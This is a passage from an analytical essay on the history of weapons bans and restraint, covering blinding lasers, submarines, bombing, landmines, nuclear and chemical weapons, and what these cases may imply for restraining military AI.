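| Anti-personnel mines (1997) | Production, storage and use | Danger to civilians | In force, but five states have left |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | Production, storage and use | Danger to civilians | In force, but Lithuania has left |

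### Explosive bullets and blinding lasers

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, to blow up ammunition stores. A version made in 1867 also exploded on hitting soft targets, such as people, and the gas and metal fragments would have caused appalling wounds. Russia offered to give the bullet up if other states did too, and in 1868 it called a conference in St Petersburg. Nineteen states agreed that in wars among themselves they would not use explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

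The governments had mixed motives. Russia had suffered about 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War a decade earlier, and it may also have wanted to stop rivals from adopting the bullet. Britain relied on technology to make up for its small army. It secured the clause limiting the ban to wars between signatories, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonies.

Armies now routinely break the letter of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration by firing projectiles under 400 grams such as tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding bullets meant for equipment. But Scharre and Lamberth note that armies have not commonly used bullets intended to explode inside a person, which the drafters wanted to prevent. That promise was easy to keep because an ordinary bullet will also put a soldier out of action. The declaration still had a later effect. When Britain defended its expanding bullets at The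 Hague in 1899, the president of the commission pointed out that the proposed ban used language much like the text Britain had accepted in 1868.

Blinding lasers are a clearer case of a pre-emptive ban. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and by the 1980s some governments feared that others would build lasers to blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986 and then took the matter to the United Nations. Most governments thought the weapons were science fiction. Campaigners also had no victims to show, so in 1994 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a pamphlet that linked lasers to the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

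The threat became more believable in early 1995, when sellers advertised two types of laser that could blind people. Human Rights Watch and other groups lobbied in Washington, and the Pentagon reversed its position and cancelled its research programme. That October, states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on excessively injurious or indiscriminate weapons. The protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently.

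No state has used a permanently blinding laser in war, according to Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), and the ban is by far the most successful one on a new type of weapon. The ban also took very little away from armies. They may still dazzle people temporarily, which often achieves the same purpose as blinding them. They may also use lasers to kill, or for sighting even if someone goes blind as a side effect.

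A post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that no weapon is inevitable. Readers replied in the comments that the Pentagon had drafted the protocol itself, and one asked what state would refuse to sign something that permitted accidental blinding. Blog comments are weak evidence about a negotiation, but these are consistent with the protocol's wording. A Just Security essay disputes the reasoning behind the ban, arguing that advances in treating blindness are undermining the Red Cross's claim that victims could never recover.

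The United States gave up a research programme under pressure, so campaigners seem to have changed what got built. How far they could repeat this with a more valuable weapon is disputed. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Crootof replies with twelve conditions that favour a ban, combined from her work and Watts's, and finds that only one, an active civil society, clearly helps the case against autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch accepts that autonomous weapons, unlike lasers, could revolutionise war, and argues that this makes a ban more urgent. That may well be true, but it also gives states more reason to refuse a ban.

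### Submarines

Submarine crews could not obey the rules that states set for them without giving up concealment, their only protection. Under the traditional law of naval war, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. If a submarine surfaced to give a warning, the merchant ship could ram it or fire on it, and the submarine had no room for the other ship's crew.

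Russia proposed banning submarines at the 1899 Hague conference. Many delegates thought submarines would be useful only for defending coasts, and the conference voted the proposal down. In 1907, states wrote further rules for naval war without saying how a submarine could follow them.

German submarine commanders mostly followed the rules for attacking merchant ships in the first months of the First World War. They fired a warning shot, searched the ship and let the crew get away. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913. Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the navy, told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive. The government, however, instructed captains to open fire on a submarine that was obviously chasing them, even if it had not attacked. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Germany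 retaliated in February 1915 by announcing that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning.

The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed and Britain refused. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, including 128 Americans. Under pressure from American protests, Germany ordered its commanders in August not to sink passenger ships without first giving warning and getting the people off safely. Attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year. Germany kept up this partial restraint on and off until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare to try to break the stalemate. The United States entered the war in April.

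After the First World War, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others objected that the problem was how navies had used them, and treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey them. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and unarmed ships could now report a submarine's position by radio. Within weeks Germany was allowing its crews to sink some merchant ships without warning. The United States, which had strongly protested German submarine attacks in 1915, ordered "unrestricted air and submarine warfare" against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

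Scharre and Lamberth blame the failure of limits on submarine warfare on the lack of a clear line, short of a total ban, that both sides could recognise. Military value seems at least as important. A rule that submarines could attack only warships would have been clear enough, but it would have deprived Germany of its best means of cutting off Britain's supplies.

### Bombing from the air

Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years, because they expected someone to build a more accurate airship. When renewal came up in 1907, several governments had changed their minds out of self-interest. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now wanted to extend it because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and opposed an extension. States may therefore support a ban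 on a weapon because it is militarily promising, if they expect to lose from it and want to deny it to those ahead. Too few major powers accepted the renewal for it to matter, and the conference settled for a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means".

An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911. A month into the First World War, a German airship attacked Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing each other's cities. German raids on Britain killed about 1,400 people, very few by the standards of that war, but they left a lasting fear of what larger fleets could do.

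Governments spent much of the 1920s and 1930s trying to prevent the bombing of civilians. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules that allowed airmen to bomb military targets but not to terrorise civilians. If airmen could hit a target only by bombing the surrounding population indiscriminately, they had to leave it alone, unless it was close to the fighting on the ground and important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government formally adopted the rules. At a disarmament conference that opened in 1932, the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether. Other delegations worried that a country could use its civil aircraft as bombers instead, and the plan failed.

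When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Polish cities heavily, arguing that Warsaw had defences and that the rule covered only undefended towns. Poland managed only one air attack on Germany in return. Hitler was far more careful with Britain, which had a large bomber force. He restricted his air force to military and industrial targets and kept for himself any decision to bomb civilians in reprisal.

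The restraint between Britain and Germany broke down in stages. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain responded by bombing oil plants, railways and factories in Germany, but its crews were so inaccurate that in practice they were hitting whole cities. On 24 August several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain then bombed Berlin, Hitler publicly promised to "eradicate" British cities, and the German bombing campaign known as the Blitz began. The Royal Air Force estimated that it and its allies eventually destroyed at least 40% of more than twenty German cities.

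Fear of retaliation explains much of this, since Germany held back only against the enemy that could retaliate. It does not explain why the two sides kept withholding poison gas after they had begun destroying each other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth explain this with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that enemies who can't negotiate need an obvious line to stop at. "No gas" is such a line, and leaders could enforce it by keeping gas in central stores. "Only military targets" was harder to enforce because it depended on many judgements by tired crews at night.

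Simplicity probably helps a ban hold, but it doesn't guarantee success. The popes had a simple rule forbidding Christians to use crossbows against each other, yet crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the twelfth century. Comparing total bans with partial ones is also difficult because states tend to accept a total ban only on a weapon they can do without. Total bans would therefore have a better record even if simplicity made no difference.

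The failed bombing rules were of some use later. In 1963 a Tokyo court judging the atomic bombings treated the 1923 draft as customary law, and in 1977 states finally agreed on formal rules for air attacks on targets on land. Some scholars conclude that an early rule is worth having even if warring parties ignore it at first, because lawyers and campaigners can build on it. They may be right, but more accurate weapons must also have made the later rules easier to accept.

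### Land mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and they can remain dangerous for decades after a war. States first tried to regulate them in a 1980 protocol that required armies to keep mines away from towns or mark the minefields. Many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

A coalition of campaign groups then pressed for a total ban on anti-personnel mines. Only 14 states supported one at a 1995 conference, which could act only by consensus, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately. In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa that forbids members to make, store, transfer or use the mines. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

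Many of the same groups went on to campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Commonly 5 to 15% of submunitions fail to explode immediately. American and British aircraft reportedly dropped 380,000 submunitions during the Kosovo war of 1999, so even a 5% failure rate would have left 19,000 live ones on the ground. In 2008, 94 states signed a ban. Its definition exempts some weapons with a few larger, self-targeting submunitions, which let Australia keep an artillery shell it wanted. Scharre and Lamberth reported in 2022 that no signatory had used cluster munitions since the ban, but that three non-signatories, Russia, Syria and Saudi Arabia, had.

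They also suggested that countries near Russia might regret giving up mines. Russian forces had laid at least seven types of mine in Ukraine by June 2022, and Finland and Ukraine had talked of leaving the treaty as early as 2014. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would withdraw. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that all five are now out, Poland last, on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025.

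Ukraine says it has "suspended" the mine treaty during the war. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine could not easily withdraw instead, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. The drafters evidently foresaw that governments would want mines most during a war, but this rule has not made Ukraine comply with the ban.

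*Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), attributes Finland's reversal on mines mainly to a new assessment of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the fighting in Ukraine. Political shifts in Finland and the United States also contributed, as did Finland's population and finances. The mines had barely changed, but Finland now thought it needed them more, which is what Watts and Crootof would lead one to expect.

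Finland is now preparing to restart domestic landmine production, according to Newdick (2026) in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that the plan is for one million mines at €100 each, or €100 million in total, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028. The treaty therefore still slows Finland down after its withdrawal, because the country has to rebuild an industry before it can lay a minefield. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, objects that the purchase endangers civilians and erodes humanitarian protections.

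More than 150 states remain in the mine treaty, and they can create difficulties for those that left. FOI expects particular trouble between Finland and Sweden, whose forces work closely together, because Sweden remains a member and interprets its obligations strictly. But mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to a count cited in Global Rift.

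The five governments that withdrew are now free to own mines, but none has yet fought a war in which it could use them. They also left openly and gave reasons, which suggests that they still felt they owed others an explanation. Even so, the case is discouraging evidence about whether norms hold under pressure, because the governments that felt most threatened abandoned a ban they had kept for years while they felt safe.

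### Missing cases and useless weapons

Maas suspects in the Verfassungsblog essay that his list is incomplete, because people tend to forget weapons that nobody built. Some decisions to drop a technology also left no public record.

Counting bans on useless weapons as restraint creates a bias in the opposite direction, since states give up nothing by accepting them. The 1980 ban on fragments that X-rays cannot detect has a perfect record, but leaving glass in a wounded soldier has no military benefit. A commenter on Duck of Minerva claims that the United States agreed to the ban because nobody was making such a weapon.

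An invented example shows how large both errors could be. Suppose states build 60 weapons that work and drop 40 other ideas. If historians know about all 60 weapons but only 10 of the dropped ideas, they will think states held back in 14% of cases (10 of 70), when states dropped 40% of their ideas. But if 30 of the dropped ideas would never have worked, states passed up only 10 of 70 workable weapons, which is also 14%. The two errors cancel out in this example, but nobody knows whether they do in the real record.

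Historians may struggle to tell whether a banned weapon was inherently useless, because the ban itself can keep it from becoming useful. Engineers stop improving a weapon their government has renounced, and officers never work out how to fight with it. Blinding lasers might look more valuable today if armies had spent thirty years developing them.

Peace can also be mistaken for restraint. Japan's rulers let gun-making dwindle for about 250 years, and Maas counts this as a case of restraint, as do Scharre and Lamberth. But the rulers had defeated their rivals at home and faced almost no threat from abroad, so they fought hardly any battles in which guns would have helped. The policy did not last long after American warships arrived in 1853 with far better cannon. England's Henry VIII restricted guns to the rich in 1523 and reversed the policy twenty years later, when he went to war with France.

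Any count of successful and failed bans also depends on when it is made. Scharre and Lamberth classed the mine treaty as generally successful in 2022, and three years later five members were leaving. Nobody can yet say how long the bans still in force will last. The most informative cases are those in which the weapon was effective, a war came and the military had the weapon available. Few cases in these lists meet all three conditions, and among those that do, the rules on submarines and bombing failed.

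### How AI differs from the restrained technologies

Maas does not think his cases are a reliable guide for AI. In the Verfassungsblog essay he names several features that seem to have helped a country or organisation give up a technology alone, and finds them absent or weaker in AI. One is a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no products to sell along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft earns nothing until it flies, so each budget review is a chance to cancel it, whereas an AI developer can sell every intermediate model to fund the next. Another is control by a single strong institution. When one ministry owns a programme, one decision can end it, but many companies and governments are developing AI. The third is public aversion, which Maas thought was weaker for AI when he wrote in 2022, though it is probably the easiest of the three to change.

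Agreements between states face further obstacles. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity, and say that promising to use "no AI" in war would be like promising in the 1890s to use no industrial technology. Inspectors can't tell from the outside what software a missile is running, and its owner could change the software after they leave.

Some uses of AI may still be easier to restrict than AI as a whole, just as states renounced bullets that explode inside people without renouncing chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth suggest looking for similarly narrow targets, or limiting things that outsiders can observe, such as the size and range of armed drones. They also point to controls on advanced computer chips, whose supply chain has a few bottlenecks. In 2020 the United States used one of these bottlenecks to cut off the Chinese company Huawei, even though the chips were made in Taiwan. Scharre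 and Lamberth warn that such controls also encourage the excluded country to build its own chip industry.

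## Archival history: why nuclear and chemical weapons were held back

Nuclear weapons since 1945 and poison gas in Europe during the Second World War are the best-known weapons that armies had in wartime and did not use. In both cases, minutes and memos record what officials said to each other in private.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later. Tannenwald describes this as almost a non-decision. Officials had long expected to use any atomic bomb they had on Germany, and when Germany surrendered first, they assumed they would use it on Japan. Years of firebombing had already worn down most objections to destroying cities. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. This is one of history's best examples of the technological imperative, which makes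 the restraint that followed harder to explain.

### Three explanations of nuclear restraint

The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that leaders held back because a nuclear-armed enemy might retaliate. It is often combined with doubts about whether nuclear weapons were useful, because bombs were scarce, targets were poor or a wider war seemed likely. Deterrence explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other after the late 1950s. It explains less well why nuclear states held back in wars against enemies without nuclear weapons, such as Britain's in the Falklands and the Soviet Union's in Afghanistan. Britain's nuclear weapons also did not deter Argentina from attacking it in 1982, and Tannenwald suggests that non-nuclear states may have expected a widespread revulsion against nuclear use to protect them.

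Tannenwald attributes the non-use of nuclear weapons to a taboo that developed after 1945. It affected American leaders through public opinion at home and abroad, and through their own beliefs about how a civilised country behaves. She argues that the overall pattern can't be explained without the taboo, though she doesn't claim that it explains every case.

Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, considers the word "taboo" far-fetched because a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write plans for nuclear war and have often considered carrying them out. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) recounts that in the Berlin crisis of 1961, advisers gave President Kennedy a plan with four phases of escalation, the last involving general nuclear war. Paul prefers the word "tradition". He argues that everyone knows how horrific a nuclear attack would be, so a state that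 used nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear country would badly damage its reputation, and leaders therefore deter themselves. He thinks this tradition only partly explains why nuclear weapons have not been used, and that governments could abandon it if their circumstances changed.

The two theories are hard to tell apart in practice, since a nuclear attack damages a state's reputation only if other people condemn it. They differ more about what would happen after an attack. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that any violation would, by definition, end a tradition of non-use. But a taboo can survive a violation, just as people still think murder is wrong even though some people commit it.

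Tannenwald proposes using officials' private discussions to test whether a taboo or practical concerns alone explain why nuclear weapons weren't used. If only practical concerns mattered, we would expect officials to have talked about targets, stockpiles and retaliation. If a taboo mattered, we would expect them to have mentioned it too, and those who wanted to use the bomb to have complained about it.

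### Korea

American forces in Korea faced possible defeat after China entered the war in November 1950. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb the year before but could do little to threaten the United States itself. President Truman's military chiefs still advised against using atomic weapons. They wanted to keep a small stockpile for Europe, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that if a bomb failed to turn the battle, the weapon would no longer deter anyone. A State Department official added that the world regarded the atomic bomb as "a peculiar monster" and would condemn its use even if conventional bombs could do the same damage. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. His refusal had limits, however. In April 1951 the new American commander in Korea received authority for an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack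 from outside Korea.

The claim that Korea had few targets is suspect, because officers tended to find good targets only if they favoured using the bomb. Hardly anyone argued that there were good targets but that bombing them would be wrong. In March 1951 a research team told General MacArthur that it had found many large targets, but that almost no troops had trained for nuclear warfare. An exercise that autumn confirmed how hard it was to locate enemy troops in time to hit them. Tannenwald suspects that American forces were unprepared partly because Truman had been reluctant to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. If so, some of the military reasons for restraint had a moral origin. But armies generally need years to absorb a new weapon, and only five had passed since Hiroshima.

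The discussions under Truman's successor, Eisenhower, are more revealing because he wanted to be free to use the bomb. By 1953 the United States had 1,187 nuclear weapons, up from 250 in 1949, so scarcity was no longer a reason to hold back. Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed using them seven times that spring. In March he agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they had to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use one given world opinion at the time. Both men resented this constraint and were talking to their own advisers, so neither had any obvious reason to invent it.

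In May 1953 the National Security Council approved a plan for attacking China the following year if peace talks failed. American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have given the order. He evidently thought he might be willing to accept public revulsion, so the prohibition at that time was a norm but not yet a taboo. Tannenwald thinks it allowed time for the war to end in other ways, which seems right, although avoiding nuclear use also took luck.

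### Vietnam and the Gulf

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using its nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states use whatever weapons they have. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and airfields, quite possibly killing fewer people than the war did. In 1964, the military chiefs told the secretary of defense that nuclear attacks would have a "far greater probability" of stopping a Chinese offensive than conventional ones.

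North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union did, and China tested its first in 1964. Bundy recalled two decades later that fear of Soviet or Chinese retaliation had counted for very little. But in February 1965 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned Johnson in a memo that using nuclear weapons on China would probably create irresistible pressure for major Soviet involvement. He added that it would expose the United States to the charge that it would use them only on non-white people. Ball's memo probably deserves more weight than Bundy's recollection because it was written at the time, and it suggests that fear of a wider war and fear of condemnation both mattered.

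Some of Johnson's officials seem to have thought it improper even to discuss using nuclear weapons. A White House memo of September 1967 listed seven ways to speed up the war and put low-yield nuclear weapons last, as "virtually unthinkable". In early 1968 the army secretly began to study nuclear options for defending the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but Washington stopped the work for fear of a leak. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, had briefed State Department planners in 1965 on imaginary weapons that used a nuclear explosion only to propel conventional ones. The planners objected even when the explosion would take place in the United States. This suggests that they opposed setting off a nuclear weapon in war, whatever damage it did. But the account is Cohen's, and he was an advocate explaining why he had lost. The planners may also have worried more about setting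 a precedent than about right and wrong.

President Nixon had few such scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few aides drew up Duck Hook, a plan for massive attacks on North Vietnam, with possible nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railways. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October, and wrote in his memoirs that the public furor had undermined it. The protesters were marching against the war as a whole and didn't know about the secret plan, but if Nixon's account is right, they helped prevent a possible nuclear attack.

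In the 1991 war over Kuwait, the United States fought Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons and little prospect of help from a nuclear power. The first President Bush had decided in December 1990 that he would not respond with nuclear or chemical weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. The country's top general, Colin Powell, had already told Defense Secretary Dick Cheney that they should not even think about nuclear weapons. Powell's memoirs also describe a study Cheney requested, which found that seriously damaging a single armoured division in the desert would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons. Tannenwald thinks the desert was well suited to nuclear weapons, but the study's finding and the coalition's ability to win without them favour a more practical explanation for the restraint.

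Tannenwald replies that the United States had such good conventional weapons partly because the stigma on nuclear ones had pushed it to develop alternatives. She may be partly right. But the same argument could make almost any military reason for restraint count as evidence of a taboo, so the Gulf War can't be used to decide between the theories. The war does illustrate a side effect she describes, in which outrage at one weapon makes others look acceptable. The coalition used fuel-air explosives, which officers compared to small nuclear blasts. It also wrecked Iraq's power and water systems, and many civilians died of disease and lack of clean water as a result.

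Paul's theory fits Eisenhower and Nixon well, since both worried about other people's reactions and neither seems to have thought nuclear weapons wrong in themselves. Tannenwald's theory better explains the officials around Johnson, who were reluctant even to analyse nuclear weapons. Both theories allow for deterrence, and the fear of a wider war was real in both Korea and Vietnam. In a later article, Tannenwald acknowledges that theorists who start from rational self-interest could also accept a taboo, as a sensible convention about a weapon that nobody can defend against.

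### What the files leave out

Private records are most convincing when officials admit something they would rather not be true, as Dulles did in 1953. The government kept his admission secret until December 1996. Historians who wrote about Korea before then, from minutes with those words blacked out, had a weaker case for the taboo.

Memoirs and interviews fill some of the gaps, but they conflict. Nixon told *Time* magazine in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times. Kissinger publicly denied that the government had ever considered it in a concrete crisis, although Nixon's chief of staff said that Kissinger had lobbied for nuclear options in 1969. Robert McNamara, Johnson's defense secretary, insisted in 1997 that world opinion played no part in restraint in Vietnam. He said that he and his colleagues had thought nuclear use wrong, as well as militarily undesirable. Tannenwald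 doubts that world opinion played no part. McNamara had by then spent years campaigning against nuclear weapons, and may have remembered his younger self as more principled than he was.

A lack of discussion in the files is even harder to interpret. Officials might not raise the subject because the taboo is very strong, or because the weapon is plainly useless. Tannenwald counts both talk about a taboo and a lack of talk about nuclear weapons as evidence for the taboo, so it is hard to say what record would count against her. The files are also incomplete. Powell wrote that he had the desert study destroyed after showing it to Cheney, and historians know about it only because he mentioned it.

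Officials also choose arguments that their colleagues will accept. A general who finds a weapon repugnant may tell other generals that there are no good targets, and a politician who merely fears losing an election may talk about morality. Historians can uncover some of these hidden motives from dates and drafts, but not all of them.

Most of the evidence is American. Tannenwald concedes that the United States may be an easy case for her theory, because its leaders answer to voters and the press. Officials in Moscow, Beijing or Islamabad may have held back for different reasons.

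### Poison gas in the world wars

Governments restricted poison gas before anyone had used it on a large scale. At The Hague in 1899, they agreed not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops released chlorine from thousands of cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, and the wind carried it to the French lines. Germany argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Britain replied with its own chlorine five months later, and both sides kept using gas until the war ended. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured roughly a million more. In the 1925 Geneva Protocol, governments agreed not to use gas in war, but they could keep stockpiles, and many reserved the right to retaliate.

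Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but neither used it against the other. Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked. Fear of retaliation is a natural explanation for Hitler's restraint. Moral objection cannot explain it, since his regime murdered more than a million people with gas in its death camps. Fear of retaliation also fits most of the wars in which one side had gas.

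| War | Could the other side reply in kind? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1915–18 | Not at first | Both sides used gas for more than three years |
| Italy and Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Italy used mustard gas |
| Japan and China, 1937–45 | Barely | Japan used gas repeatedly |
| Britain and Germany, 1939–45 | Yes | Neither used it in battle |
| United States and Japan, 1941–45 | Barely, by the end | The United States held back |
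| Iraq and Iran, 1980–88 | Barely | Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents |
| Iraq and the American-led coalition, 1991 | Yes, as far as Iraq knew | Iraq held back |
| Syrian civil war | No | The government used sarin and chlorine |

Fear of retaliation does not explain two cases well. On the Western Front, the certainty of retaliation did not stop either side once both were using gas. And by 1945, Japan could have done little to answer an American gas attack. That May, General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested that American troops might use gas on Japanese soldiers holding out in fortified positions, but Washington never approved it. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first.

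Two political scientists, Richard Price and Jeffrey Legro, offered other explanations in the 1990s. Price emphasised stigma. He argued that because governments had singled out gas in 1899, anyone who used it had to justify doing so in a way that nobody had to justify using artillery. The stigma did not prevent the First World War's gas attacks, but it survived them and grew stronger. It was weaker when the victims were people Europeans considered uncivilised, which may have made it easier for Italy to gas Ethiopians.

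Legro emphasised military culture, meaning an armed service's settled ideas about how to fight. He compared what Britain and Germany did with submarines, bombers and gas in the Second World War. Germany's navy expected its submarines to attack merchant ships, and it soon abandoned the rules against sinking them without warning. Britain's air force had been built around bombing the enemy's homeland, and it pushed to escalate the air war. Neither army had made gas central to its plans, and the German army relied on fast movement, which contaminated ground would have slowed. So nobody influential was pressing to use gas. Legro's theory has the advantage of explaining why the limits on submarines and bombing failed while the ban on gas held between the same two enemies, even though the submarine rules were at least as explicit.

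In July 1944, with German flying bombs hitting London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a cold-blooded study of gas attacks on Germany. He thought it absurd to bring morality into the matter, since everybody had used gas in the previous war. The chiefs replied that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. Churchill was unconvinced but gave in, saying he could not take on the parsons and the warriors at the same time. The chiefs' reluctance supports Legro, and their reasons support the theory of retaliation. The remark about parsons suggests that Churchill also expected moral opposition, as Price would predict, although he did not share the moral objection himself.

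Stigma may have caused some of the military's lack of interest in gas. Armies were using gas routinely by 1918, so soldiers had not always been averse to it. Twenty years of public revulsion between the wars could have discouraged ambitious officers from making a career in chemical warfare, much as Truman's reluctance may have left his army unprepared for nuclear war. But officers also had good practical reasons to dislike a weapon that depended on the wind and forced their own men to wear masks. Fear of retaliation is still the best explanation for restraint between Britain and Germany, and military culture helps explain why that fear was enough to prevent gas use. Stigma matters most as an explanation where retaliation was unlikely, as with the United States and Japan, but there are few such cases, and in most of the others one side used gas anyway.

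### Iraq and Syria

Iraq broke the ban more seriously than any state had since 1945. It attacked Iranian troops with mustard gas from 1983 and with nerve agents from 1984, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of people, mostly civilians, in the Kurdish town of Halabja. United Nations experts confirmed the use of gas in 1984, but the Security Council responded weakly, and several governments kept helping Iraq because they did not want Iran to win. Iraq denied the attacks for years, and when its foreign minister admitted them in 1988, he still felt the need to justify them by claiming that Iran had used gas first.

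Governments later responded with a much stronger treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993. It forbids members to make or keep chemical weapons as well as to use them, and it created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid some of its programme, and investigators from the OPCW, the treaty's monitoring body, blamed its air force for several later attacks. In 2021 member states voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia, its ally, had blocked stronger action at the United Nations. President Assad apparently judged that the military benefits of using chemical weapons outweighed these penalties.

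Since Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government has treated his chemical arsenal as criminal and worked to eliminate it. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored those rights in July 2026, citing a significant change in circumstances. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026) adds that the OPCW's executive council made the decision by consensus. Syria announced in September that it had started destroying some of what remained of the arsenal, according to *Olabi* (Hadawe, 2026). *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes the OPCW's praise in November. The last three reports come from Syria's state news agency, which has a strong incentive to stress the break with Assad. The new rulers evidently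 expect to gain standing by giving up chemical weapons.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The OPCW has confirmed three times that samples from the front in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas that the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids armies to use as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2024) first found it in a grenade and in soil from a trench near the village of Illinka. The OPCW (2025) then found it in grenades from dugouts and in nearby soil and plants. The third report, OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), covers an incident near Mariivka on 28 February 2025. All seven samples from that visit, including the remains of a drone, contained CS, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chemical weapons watchdog again finds banned tear gas in Ukraine samples*.

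These findings identify the chemical but not who used it. The OPCW did not try to identify the source in its first report, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical weapons watchdog says banned gas found in Ukraine samples* (2024), and it blamed neither side in the second. In November 2026 it circulated a Ukrainian investigation that blames Russia for the first incident, according to Ukrinform's *ОЗХЗ на запит України оприлюднила розслідування про застосування військами Росії речовини CS*. Ukraine also counts more than 12,500 incidents involving Russian munitions with hazardous chemicals, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*. The OPCW has tested samples from only a few of these.

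The United States went further in 2024, when it concluded that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and imposed sanctions, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. The Netherlands and Germany reported in 2025 that Russia's use of banned chemicals was increasing.

Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW's executive council that Russian drones drop gas munitions to force soldiers out of their shelters and into the open, where other weapons can presumably hit them. Mustard gas had the same purpose in the American plan of 1953. Ukrainian troops might be able to reply with their own tear gas, but that is a much milder threat than the one that restrained Britain and Germany, so fear of retaliation probably does little to discourage either side.

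The norm against chemical weapons has survived violations, in that governments still treat them as violations. Russia does not defend gas as an ordinary weapon, but accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals and has asked the OPCW to send experts to investigate, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026). In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, with only 46 votes, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Such votes are weak evidence about gas in particular, because they can reflect anger about the whole invasion. But the longer record also suggests that the norm survives violations. Governments wrote the Geneva Protocol after the mass gas attacks of the First World War, and a stronger convention after Iraq's gas attacks. That is encouraging for anyone who fears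 that a single nuclear attack would make nuclear war acceptable, although gas never killed on the scale that nuclear weapons could.

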